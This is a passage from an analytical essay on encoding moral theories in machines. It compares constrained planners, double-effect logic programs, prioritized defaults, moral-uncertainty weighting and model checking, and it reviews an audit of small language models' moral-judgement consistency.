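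### Duties as limits on maximising

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, separate a machine's task from its ethics. The task is a decision model with states, actions, probabilities and rewards, like the Utilibot's. The ethics is a moral principle, ρ, which each policy either passes or fails. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, state the planner's problem in one line:

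maximise *V*(π) subject to ρ(π)

*V*(π) is the value of following policy π, and the planner looks for the policy with the highest value among those that pass. Svegliato and colleagues offer versions of ρ for divine command theory, virtue ethics and prima facie duties, which are duties that hold unless a weightier one conflicts with them. They tested the method in driving simulations and in a user study with planning and robotics experts.

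*V* usually measures progress on the task, such as how soon a car arrives. The planner is utilitarian only if the programmer makes *V* a sum of welfare, and somebody must then decide whose welfare counts. The beings who count form what philosophers call the moral community, an idea that Nashed and colleagues add to the method.

Suppose a van is carrying blood to a hospital. Speeding past a school is worth 10, taking the ring road is worth 6, and staying in the depot is worth 0. If ρ forbids speeding past schools, the planner picks the ring road, which is worth 4 less than speeding. Now suppose the ring road is shut and ρ also requires the van to deliver urgent blood within the hour. Speeding breaks one duty and staying breaks the other, so no policy satisfies ρ. The programmer can't fix this by making the van stay in the depot whenever the planner returns nothing, because staying there also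 violates ρ.

The programmer could relax a duty by capping the risk of breaking it, for example by allowing a 1 per cent chance of speeding past the school. More policies would then pass. But a risk below the cap would not count against a policy at all, and no benefit could justify a risk slightly above it.

Another remedy is to choose the course of action that violates the principles least. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, ETHAN, which Louise Dennis and others designed for situations where civil aviation rules conflict. ETHAN treats harm to people as the most serious violation, followed by harm to animals, damage to the machine itself and damage to property. It can therefore act where a strict planner would return no plan, though it shares the weakness of every lexicographic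 ranking.

A utilitarian theory can also supply an agent's constraints instead of its goal. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) train an agent to pursue a mission, such as getting quickly from A to B, while obeying a formula in deontic logic. Their logic, Expected Act Utilitarianism, is related to Horty's but is probabilistic, so its obligations can depend on how likely each future is. The agent improves its policy step by step, and Makarova and Abbas show that it reaches a constrained local maximum, where no small permitted change would serve the mission better, although a very different policy might.

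### A utilitarian test among other tests

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, put three tests to every action, together with the agent's reasons for it. An action passes the generalisation test if the agent can rationally believe that its reasons would still hold if everyone with those reasons acted the same way. An ambulance driver who uses the siren on every trip, just to arrive sooner, fails it if other drivers would start ignoring sirens. The autonomy test rules out actions that are incompatible with other people's ethical plans, unless those people have given informed consent. The utilitarian test is:

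*u*(*A*) ≥ *u*(*A*′) for every available *A*′ that passes the other two tests

An action is therefore compared only with alternatives that have already passed the non-utilitarian tests. If it is the only one to pass them, it also passes the utilitarian test, however bad its results.

In one example from Kim and colleagues, a pedestrian dashes in front of a car while another car follows closely behind. If the front driver brakes, the car behind may crash into theirs, but the rear driver might escape unhurt, so braking is compatible with the rear driver's plans. Failing to brake would kill or seriously injure the pedestrian, which is incompatible with almost anyone's plans. Only braking passes the autonomy test, so the front driver should brake, and Kim and colleagues see no need to compare utilities.

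The autonomy test depends on what is possible, however improbable. The driver should therefore brake even if a crash is 90 per cent likely and the vehicle behind is a full minibus. If the pedestrian also had a slim chance of jumping clear, failing to brake would pass the autonomy test too, and the choice would depend on the utilitarian test. A tiny change in the facts can therefore determine whether the number of passengers in the minibus affects the decision.

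The same reasoning gives no answer in the switch version of the trolley problem. Throwing the switch is incompatible with the plans of the person on the side track, and leaving it alone is incompatible with the plans of the five people on the main track. Both options fail, and the formulas don't rank options that fail.

### The doctrine of double effect in code

The doctrine of double effect is meant for cases in which every option does some harm. It traditionally permits an action with a good and a bad effect on four conditions. The act itself must be good or neutral, the agent must intend only the good effect, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and the good must be important enough to justify the harm. Berreby and colleagues encoded these conditions in the program that judged the doctor's three treatments. In simplified form, the rules are:

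```
imp(dde1,A) :- bad(A).
imp(dde2,A) :- causes(A,E1), causes(E1,E2), bad(E1), good(E2).
imp(dde3,A) :- total(A,N), N<0.
```

The doctrine permits any action that none of these three rules forbids. The rule `dde2` covers both intention and means, because Berreby and colleagues hold that using an event as a means amounts to intending it. Applying the rules to HERA's equations for the trolley cases gives these results.

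| Requirement | Throwing the switch | Pushing the man |
|---|---|---|
| The act is not bad in itself | Met | Met, if pushing is neutral |
| No bad effect leads to a good one | Met | Not met, because his death saves the five |
| The total is not negative | Met: –1 + 5 = 4 | Met: –1 + 5 = 4 |
| Verdict | Permissible | Impermissible |

The act utilitarian permits both actions. The doctrine permits throwing the switch and forbids the push, but only if the programmer sets up the model and the rules suitably. If the model has a separate variable for the collision, the man's death becomes a side effect and the push would be permitted. The rules must also count a rescue as an effect. HERA can do this, but the 2017 program traces only events that occur, and five people staying alive is not an event. It would therefore find no good effect in either action, so `dde2` would not forbid the push, and `dde3`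 would forbid even throwing the switch because the total would be –1.

Refraining has a total of –4 in both cases, so `dde3` forbids it if the programmer lists it as an option. In the footbridge case, the program then permits neither pushing nor refraining, but most defenders of the doctrine would expect the bystander to be allowed to stand still. To allow this, the programmer has to exempt refraining from the test, which means building in a moral difference between killing and letting die.

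In the doctor's case, when helpfulness defines the good, the doctrine permits only Beta, because Alpha has a negative total and Gamma's transplants use patients' deaths as a means. Act utilitarianism permits only Gamma, so following the doctrine instead results in a net 15 more deaths. When the right to life defines the good, the doctrine also permits Alpha but still forbids Gamma.

Berreby and colleagues also encoded two stricter rules, both of which forbid all three treatments. One is a code of conduct that prohibits any action that causes a killing. The other is based on Kant's principle that one must never treat people merely as means. It forbids an action if any of its effects involves a person and was not the action's aim. This is far stricter than Kant in one way, since it forbids an injection that cures a patient but leaves a sore arm. As printed, the rule is also far laxer than Kant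 in another way, because it permits a murder if the victim's death is the aim and there are no side effects.

### Rules that give way to other rules

A programmer can also let duties give way to one another. Raymond Reiter, who shaped the modern situation calculus, introduced default logic in 1980 for rules that normally hold. A default allows a conclusion as long as nothing else one has concluded contradicts it. Suppose a would-be murderer asks where your friend is hiding, and two defaults apply:

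```
truthful :- asked, not secret.
secret   :- danger, not truthful.
```

If someone asks you a question, you normally answer truthfully, and if a friend is in danger, you normally keep their hiding place secret. Once the programmer adds `asked` and `danger` as facts, the solver finds two answer sets, one in which you answer truthfully and one in which you keep the secret. A cautious program that accepts only what is true in both answer sets would conclude neither that you should answer truthfully nor that you should keep the secret.

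After his dominance-based logic of obligation, Horty developed an account of moral reasons as prioritized defaults. When a higher-priority default applies, it overrides any lower-priority default that supports the opposite conclusion. If protecting a friend ranks above truthfulness, only the answer set in which the agent keeps the secret remains.

Kant held that one may not lie even to the murderer, which corresponds to the reverse priority. His critic Benjamin Constant replied that we owe the truth only to people with a right to it. This restricts the truthfulness rule instead of ranking it below another, so the rule would not apply to the murderer at all. In 2007 Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, later one of the designers of the doctor's program, used answer set programming to compare how different ethical systems treat lying. Such an encoding can show exactly where the systems disagree, but not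 which of them is right.

A utilitarian verdict can be added as one more default rule: if an action has the best total, perform it. Its priority relative to the duties determines how much the totals affect the decision. If it ranks first, the duties matter only when totals tie, and if it ranks last, it matters only when no duty applies or the duties leave several actions open. A priority between two defaults doesn't depend on the amounts at stake, so it is the same whether a lie would save one friend or a thousand.

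### Separating moral reasons from goals

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, build on Horty's account. They object that most AI agents mix moral requirements and ordinary goals in a single decision function, which makes the moral part hard to inspect or challenge separately. Their architecture, GRACE, has three modules. The moral module applies defaults and priorities to determine which types of action are permissible. The decision module, which can be almost any existing agent, chooses the action that best serves its goal within those limits. The guard blocks the chosen action if it doesn't fit a permissible type.

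A moral advisor, such as a person or a committee, corrects the system case by case. Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary AI therapist. The therapist starts with two defaults, to protect sensitive information and to follow the patient's wishes, and the second has priority. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The patient's location is sensitive, so the privacy default applies and the therapist alerts no one. The advisor objects that it should have reported the danger, and the moral module adds a default to report foreseeable harm, which takes priority over privacy.

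Another message contains the same plan, along with a request that the therapist not intervene. The default about reporting harm conflicts with the default about wishes. Because nobody has ranked the two, the moral module passes both options as permissible to the decision module, which chooses between them.

In a deadlock, a planner with strict constraints has no options left, while GRACE keeps every option that an undefeated reason supports. This avoids paralysis, but it leaves the hardest moral choice to the module that pursues the goal. Jahn and colleagues suggest that this module could estimate the real danger and the chance that an intervention would work, which is close to what a utilitarian would do. A module whose goal was to keep patients using the service might choose differently. The system also learned about reporting harm only after it had failed to report it, so its designers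 would want the advisor to find such gaps before a patient encountered them.

Jahn and colleagues report no experiments with GRACE in this paper. They cite two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, and leave systematic evaluation for later. Dargasz (2025) tested an agent of this kind in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. The agent has to carry a package across a narrow bridge. It may knock people off the bridge if it collides with them, and people who fall into the water drown unless it rescues them.

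The agent treats the duty not to push anyone as a filter that blocks dangerous moves, and the duty to rescue as a separate task, for which Dargasz trains another neural network. In her initial tests, the agent learned which facts were moral reasons from the feedback of a rule-based program that stood in for a human judge, then acted on the resulting duties. The tests therefore show that the agent can learn rules somebody has already written down, but not that it could learn from people who disagree or explain themselves badly. Dargasz calls the results promising but found limitations in both the architecture and the implementation.

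Dargasz argues that if the agent ranks rescue first, it may be justified in pushing someone off the bridge to reach a drowning person. That ranking alone doesn't account for how many people are on the bridge or whether the agent could pull them out afterwards, both of which would matter to a utilitarian. She lists the neglect of consequences and their probabilities among the framework's problems, and proposes that future work use expected outcomes to set the agent's priorities.

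### Weighing the facts instead of the principles

Baldi and colleagues' system, wABA, leaves the final decision to a person. In one example, a care robot brings medicine to a severely ill patient with reduced mental capacity, who refuses it. Beneficence, the duty to promote the patient's well-being, supports giving the medicine, while autonomy supports respecting the refusal. In the unweighted version, the solver finds two acceptable positions, one for each principle.

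The weighted version assigns weights only to the facts, not to the principles. The risk of physical harm has a weight of 7 out of 10, and the strength of the refusal has a weight of 9. An argument is as strong as its weakest fact, so each principle attacks the other with a strength of 7. The user can also set an inconsistency budget, which lets the solver ignore attacks up to that strength. A budget of 7 adds a third position, in which the robot upholds both principles but also both gives and withholds the medicine. This position shows how serious the conflict is, but the robot could not act on it.

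Baldi and colleagues conclude that the system slightly recommends withholding the medicine, because withholding it has a weight of 9 and giving it has a weight of 7. This comparison puts the strength of a refusal and the risk of harm on one scale, so it assumes how much of one offsets the other, even though the principles have no weights. A refusal of strength 6 would have reversed the recommendation.

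The patient's reduced capacity also affects the calculation only by raising the estimated risk. This strengthens the case for the medicine but leaves the weight of the refusal unchanged. Anderson and colleagues accepted a patient's refusal of the antibiotic because that patient was competent, so on their view the first question here would be whether this patient's refusal deserves a weight of 9.

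### When the programmer is unsure which theory is right

In all these designs, someone must first decide which duties there are and how they rank. A programmer who is unsure which moral theory is correct could instead assign each theory a credence, or degree of confidence. The program then multiplies each theory's value for an action by the theory's credence and adds the results, just as an expected utility calculation weights the value of each outcome by its probability.

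Suppose the programmer has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a theory of duties, and applies both to the footbridge case. Under the theory of duties, pushing the man scores –10 and refraining scores 0. The utilitarian values can come from HERA's totals, which count survival as well as death, or from deaths alone.

| | Push | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian value, counting survival and death | 4 | –4 |
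| Utilitarian value, counting deaths only | –1 | –5 |
| Value under the theory of duties | –10 | 0 |
| Weighted sum with survival and death | 0.6 × 4 – 0.4 × 10 = –1.6 | 0.6 × –4 = –2.4 |
| Weighted sum with deaths only | 0.6 × –1 – 0.4 × 10 = –4.6 | 0.6 × –5 = –3 |

The program recommends pushing if it counts survival and refraining if it counts only deaths. For a utilitarian the two ways of counting are equivalent, since both rank pushing first and differ only in scale. But the scale determines how much weight utilitarianism gets against the other theory, and neither theory determines which scale to use. If the theory of duties forbids killing absolutely, with a value of minus infinity, even a one-in-a-million credence in that theory is enough to rule out the push.

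In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman introduce algorithms that balance reward functions with incomparable scales, and test them on multi-step moral dilemmas. One method is a vote in which each theory's influence depends on its credence, so doubling all of a theory's rewards gives it no extra votes. In the footbridge dilemma, utilitarianism beats the theory of duties by 0.6 to 0.4 under either way of counting.

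In a single vote between two theories, however, the one with the higher credence always wins, even if the options are nearly equal under that theory and one of them is an atrocity under the other. Giving each theory a fixed number of votes for a whole series of decisions reduces this problem, because a theory can save its votes for the decisions with the highest stakes. Suppose utilitarianism has 60 votes and the theory of duties has 40, to use over two decisions. If utilitarianism puts 30 on each, the theory of duties can win the footbridge decision by putting all 40 there. A utilitarian strategy that anticipated this would also put more votes on the footbridge, so the result depends on how the program has each strategy predict the other's votes.

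The programmer could instead rescale each theory so that its best and worst options are always 1 apart. Pushing then wins by 0.6 to 0.4. But suppose somebody adds a third option that neither theory would choose. It would kill 41 people, and the theory of duties rates it as equal to pushing. On the utilitarian scale, the gap between pushing and refraining shrinks from 1 to 0.1, so the weight in favor of pushing falls from 0.6 to 0.06. Adding the option therefore makes refraining win by 0.4 to 0.06.

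Hypothetical retrospection needs no common scale across theories because it compares outcomes within one theory at a time. If the selected policy has a non-acceptability above 0, Kolker and colleagues take this as a sign of a moral dilemma. Their planner can therefore act on its best policy and still report an objection to it.

### Whether duties hide a trade-off

A utilitarian can object that constraints and priorities contain trade-offs that nobody has argued for. Choosing Beta over Gamma under the doctrine of double effect means giving up a net 15 lives to avoid using 30 people's deaths as a means, as if each such use were at least as bad as losing another half a life. This figure isn't in the code, which would still forbid Gamma if the treatment saved a thousand more patients. If the programmer had to write down a weight for each such use, other people could at least ask whether it was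 reasonable.

Defenders of duties can reply that utilitarian weights are no better supported. Somebody decided that one cure makes up for one death in the doctor's case, and somebody would have to choose the credences for the footbridge. Asking people for their weights doesn't settle the matter either. Kim and colleagues argue that facts about people's preferences can't by themselves show what anyone ought to do. They also cite research finding that professional ethicists' intuitions are as vulnerable to bias as other people's. That is also a problem for GRACE, which depends on its advisor's judgement.

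Another reply is that a duty is not a numerical penalty at all. Suppose five strangers are each about to push someone off a bridge, and a robot can stop them all only by pushing someone itself. A program that assigns a large negative value to every push will recommend one push to prevent five, however large the value is. A constraint on the robot's own conduct forbids that push, and no weight on the number of pushes can reproduce this verdict. The utilitarian is therefore wrong to read the constraint as a hidden weight of this kind. The utilitarian will answer that this makes the constraint harder to defend, because a robot that obeys it lets five people suffer the same wrong that it refuses to do to one.

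## Checking an encoding, and the evidence on what such systems can decide

Any of these programs can go wrong in three ways. The program may not follow its rules, the rules may not capture the utilitarian theory the designers had in mind, and the theory, even when encoded correctly, may give verdicts that people have good reason to reject. A proof that the program follows its rules excludes only the first kind of mistake.

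### Checking every possible run

Model checking can answer the question about the program in some limited cases. A model checker works through every sequence of decisions a system could make, for every combination of incoming information, and tests whether a stated property always holds. If it doesn't, the checker returns a counterexample that shows the designers a situation where the system violates the property.

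Dennis, Fisher and colleagues applied this method to ETHAN, the aviation system that ranks harm to people above harm to animals, the aircraft and property, in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016). An uncrewed aircraft has to make an emergency landing, and the available sites may include an empty field, an empty public road, a field with power lines and a field with people in it. The checker tried every combination of available sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only if there is no empty field. *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, by Dennis, describes other runs in which the checker varied which principles each plan violated, or whether the plans succeeded.

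The guarantee covers only ETHAN's own ranking. Landing on the road and landing under the power lines both break only the rule about property, so they rank equally even if one would do far more damage. Landing in a field with one person ranks the same as landing in a field with a hundred, because a plan either breaks the rule against harming people or doesn't. A utilitarian would object to both results, but the aircraft passes the check because it follows its own ranking.

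Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, checked a utilitarian program in the same way. Their smart home system, Juno, uses HERA's rules and can turn on the lights, start a games console or evacuate the house. They checked this property:

□(*B*(fire) → ◇*D*(evacuate))

The symbol □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". *B*(fire) means the system believes there is a fire, and *D*(evacuate) means it attempts an evacuation. The checker proved the property for the utilitarian version of Juno and for a Kantian version, which forbids using people merely as means. The Kantian rule only rules out actions, so the designers used utilitarian totals to choose among the actions that remained.

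When noisy children disturb a parent, the utilitarian house starts the games console so that the parent can watch television. The Kantian house doesn't, because the children gain nothing from the parent watching television, but it does start the console if the parent is trying to wrap the children's Christmas presents.

Each part of the property limits what the proof guarantees. If the smoke detector fails, the system never believes there is a fire, so the property holds even if the house burns down. "Eventually" sets no deadline, and an attempted evacuation can fail because a door is jammed. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) studies a robot that tries to keep people from falling into a hole. The paper explicitly states the main condition for its guarantee that a person won't fall in, which is that the robot can always find a safe path to anyone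 it believes to be in danger.

### The house that would not evacuate

*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a version of the smart home that followed the doctrine of double effect. A fire breaks out at night, and the residents can find their way out only if the lights are on. Having the lights on counts as –1, because it uses electricity, and the residents' safety counts as 10, so turning on the lights and evacuating totals 9. No other option totals more than 0, so an act utilitarian would permit only turning on the lights and evacuating.

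The program forbade it because the doctrine rules out a bad effect that serves as a means to a good one, and the lights were a slightly bad effect that enabled people to leave. The program followed its rules exactly, and the encoding had looked correct to its designers. Dennis and Fisher use the case to argue that an encoding needs further checking even after the people affected have approved it, since they could easily have missed the problem too.

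They now lean towards attaching the –1 to the consumption of electricity, which results from the lights but doesn't help anyone leave. The total would still be 9. But the simplified encoding they print would need another change, because the doctrine also requires the agent to intend something good. The encoding lists leaving the house as an intended effect but gives it no value, and it doesn't list being safe as intended. If unlisted values count as 0, the program would forbid evacuation even in daylight.

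A scenario test can catch such mistakes because it states the desired result separately from the encoding. The designers tried to verify that the house always evacuates in a fire, whatever the time of day, which is clearly the right result even if dilemmas like the trolley problem remain unsettled.

### Testing whether the rules are utilitarian

A programmer can test whether an encoding captures act utilitarianism without knowing the right verdict in any particular case. The programmer changes a case in a way that shouldn't affect the verdict, then runs the program again to see whether the verdict changes.

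| Change | What act utilitarianism requires | What a failure reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Swap two people's welfare in every outcome | The same verdict | The program favours a particular person |
| Add an option worse than all the others | The same verdict on the old options | The program rescales values to fit the available options |
| Multiply every outcome value by 10 | The same verdict | The program uses a fixed threshold, limits the size of numbers, or mixes in another theory |
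| Give one person 10 extra units in every outcome | The same verdict | The program compares totals with zero, or takes account of how welfare is distributed |
| Divide one outcome into two that are equally good | The same verdict | The program counts outcomes instead of adding up their value |
| Improve the result of a permissible action | The action stays permissible | The program adds up incorrectly |

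The test with 10 extra units distinguishes a utilitarian program from one that maximises the welfare of the worst-off person. Suppose one plan gives Anna 2 units and Ben 6, and another gives them 3 each. The utilitarian program picks the first plan, and the other program picks the second. If Anna gets 10 more units whatever happens, the first plan gives Anna 12 and Ben 6, and the second gives Anna 13 and Ben 3. The utilitarian program still picks the first plan, but the other program switches to the first plan because Ben is now the worst off under both.

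The test in the last row would have exposed the fault in the doctor's rule-utilitarian code, which counted two equal totals only once. In the earlier example, the program permitted all three treatments when their totals were –5, –5 and 8, but it would forbid all three if one of the –5 totals improved to –4.

A programmer should also change one weight slightly, although a different verdict here doesn't prove the code wrong. In the burning building, raising the weight of safety from 1 to 1.01 was enough to rule out fighting the fire first. A utilitarian can accept the new verdict because the totals changed. But nobody could defend a weight of 1.01 over one of 0.99, so a program should report a verdict this sensitive as a close call.

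### Ninety cases for a service robot

Reichert and colleagues included a swap test in their study of the robot that two people want to use at once. They invented ten users and paired them in all 45 possible ways, with each user interrupting the other in turn. The designers worked out the expected results of these 90 cases by hand. The program matched all 90, and swapping the roles never changed who went first. In separate timing runs with up to 100 considerations per user, most decisions took between 1 and 1.6 seconds.

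The perfect score shows that the program follows its rules, because the designers had applied the same rules to the same ratings. The study took place in simulation, with no real users who might have found the decisions unfair.

The swap result also depends on which users the designers invented. The robot first makes an offer on behalf of the person who interrupts, and accepts it if the current user's ratings favour that person. In the published ratings, Alice rates old age 2 and health conditions 5, while Bob rates them 4 and 3. If Alice were elderly and Bob had a health condition, each would think the other should go first, so the robot would serve whichever of them interrupted. The ten invented users can't have included such a pair. Adding up both people's ratings would give Bob 8 and Alice 6, so Bob would go first whoever interrupted.

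### Whether people's judgements are evidence

Public agreement is disputed evidence that a utilitarian program's verdicts are correct. Most people reject pushing the man off the footbridge, but a faithful encoding of act utilitarianism permits it. A programmer who changed the program to match public opinion would make it less utilitarian.

Anderson and colleagues took intuitions like this one as a reason to move away from Jeremy's theory, while a convinced utilitarian would give up the intuition. Dennis and Fisher point out that people don't generally agree on many trolley cases, and that small differences in presentation greatly affect their answers. A program's agreement with people's verdicts is more informative where utilitarians and their critics expect the same verdict. For example, failing to evacuate a burning house would be a fault in the program whatever moral theory its designers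 hold.

In *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure*, Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues avoided this dispute by asking people how hard a dilemma was instead of what to do. They compared the switch case with one in which doctors can save either a pregnant woman or her triplets, and with the case of the overloaded boat, which has four people aboard.

In the boat case, the biggest person dies either way. Throwing him into the sea saves three people and leaves nobody worse off, so it dominates doing nothing. In the other two cases, acting kills someone who would otherwise have lived. Kuhnert and colleagues therefore predicted that people would find the boat case easier.

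They recruited 60 people online, told them to aim at saving lives, and asked which case in each pair was harder.

| Pair | Harder according to participants |
|---|---|
| Pregnancy and switch | Pregnancy 30, switch 30 |
| Pregnancy and boat | Pregnancy 38, boat 22 |
| Switch and boat | Switch 44, boat 16 |

Both differences involving the boat were statistically significant. Participants also rated, from 0 to 100, how much harder their chosen case was, and those ratings did not differ significantly.

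The choices don't fit the idea that people simply compare totals and find close calls hard. If they did, the switch case should have been the easiest, because acting saves a net four lives there, compared with three in the boat case and two in the pregnancy case. But most participants found the switch case harder than the boat case. The boat was the only case of its kind in the experiment, so something else about the story may have made it seem easier. The 60 participants split evenly on whether the pregnancy or the switch case was harder, but a sample of that size could miss a real difference.

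A case that people find hard can be simple for a program. *Models for ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017) defines a dilemma as a choice in which an ethical principle can't indicate the best option. By that definition, the switch case isn't a dilemma under HERA's utilitarian rule, because one option totals 4 and the other –4. It would be one only if the totals were equal.

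Many published results also come from cases the designers wrote themselves, including the doctor's treatments, the burning building and the lost insulin. Such cases can show that a method works as intended, but not how often it would fail on cases other people wrote. In 2021, Dennis listed benchmarking among the field's open questions.

### Giving reasons for a verdict

People can also judge a verdict by the reasons for it. In *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, Lindner and Möllney extended HERA to derive reasons from the same formulas it uses to reach a verdict. A sufficient reason is a smallest set of facts that guarantees the verdict, and a necessary reason is a condition without which the verdict would have been different. Lindner and Möllney consider a necessary reason especially concise if it is also part of a sufficient one.

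In their example, a trolley is heading for one person, and pulling a lever would send it towards another. Under the do-no-harm principle, the program can explain that pulling the lever is impermissible because it causes the second person's death. If pulling the lever killed two people, either death alone would make it impermissible, so neither would be necessary for that verdict. The program would then have no concise reason to give and would have to use the other kinds.

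Their printed definitions contain a slip that a single test case would expose. Both "good" and "bad" require a utility above zero, so under a literal reading a rescue counts as bad and a death doesn't. Their reported results show that the program used the intended definition.

The method is fast for the do-no-harm principle in this case but takes several minutes for double effect, because the program lists every smallest sufficient set and there can be exponentially many. Lindner and Möllney demonstrate it only for duties and do-no-harm. A utilitarian verdict would need reasons of another form, since their logical language can express that an outcome is good or bad but can't compare two utilities. The reason for giving Gamma is that its total of 20 is at least as high as the other totals, 5 and –5. The doctor might learn more from being told that the verdict would change once a death counts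 more than 3.5 times as much as a cure.

A reason for an action can be correct and still be inappropriate to give. Lindner and Möllney cite the philosopher Michael Stocker's example of visiting a friend in hospital. The friend would hardly like to hear that the visit causes no harm, and hearing that their pleasure raised total utility would be little better.

### Who supplies the facts and weights

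Someone has to write an encoding before any of these checks can be run. Juno's designers found that users had trouble specifying the goals of each action, because this could require a strong grasp of how causes and effects were connected. So they asked users only for the general goals of the house, such as keeping people safe, and had the program work out which actions served those goals.

The weights can also depend on circumstances. In an example from the same work, turning a light off is worth 1, and poor visibility counts as –10 during the day and evening and 0 at night. If a light is on at night, the house's program calculates 1 + 0 = 1 and turns it off, even if somebody is walking downstairs. In the longer case study, the designers give visibility a positive value when people are awake at night. More careful calculation by the program could not have revealed this missing condition.

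Model checking can cover every combination of the conditions the designers listed, which is 1,024 combinations for ten yes-or-no conditions, but it tests only the properties someone has stated. Dennis and colleagues also ask who is consulted about an encoding, who is left out, and what happens if it fails to capture people's values.

### Language models as translators and judges

A language model could take over some of this work by turning an ordinary description of a case into facts and rules for a solver. The solver would apply the same theory every time, but its verdict would depend on the translation. If a case needs 20 statements and the model has an independent 98 per cent chance of getting each one right, it has only about a 67 per cent chance of getting all 20 right.

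*Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) instead used translation into logic to find contradictions in language models' own moral judgements. The researchers wrote four scenarios and asked three models about each, using three wordings for each of three moral theories, which produced 108 answers. Human annotators and software agents based on Google's Gemini translated the answers into modal logic, which can express what is necessary, possible, obligatory or permissible. The researchers then compared each model's three answers about the same scenario under the same theory.

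| Conflicting pairs of answers | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of duties | 2 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 9 of 36 |
| Utilitarianism | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 7 of 36 |

The paper's summary gives a contradiction rate of up to 78 per cent. That figure comes from 7 of 9 pairs in one scenario, about lying to a mother with dementia, under the theory of duties. For utilitarianism, the rate over all scenarios is 19 per cent, although the paper prints 22. All three models are small and open, so the results may not hold for the much larger models of 2026.

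Some of the utilitarian conflicts may not be mistakes. In one wording of a scenario about library funding, money for small rural branches would do more good than money for busy city ones. In another, spreading the money evenly would reduce total library use. A consistent utilitarian should favour the small branches in the first case and might well favour the busy ones in the second. Nokhiz and colleagues suggest that such differences in implied utility may explain some of the changes in the models' answers.

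The translation can also create a conflict. Llama's first answer was that funding the small branches is "morally justifiable" and "morally correct", which the translators recorded as an obligation. Its second was that funding the busy branches could be considered justifiable. Two options can both be justifiable, as when their totals tie, so the answers contradict each other only if "correct" is translated as "obligatory".

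A solver would have the same problem with a translated case, because it works only from the translation, even if the original text made a weaker claim. A programmer could have the language model translate several wordings of one case and compare the verdicts. A person should check the translations if the verdicts differ, but even if the verdicts agree, the translations may all omit the same side effect.
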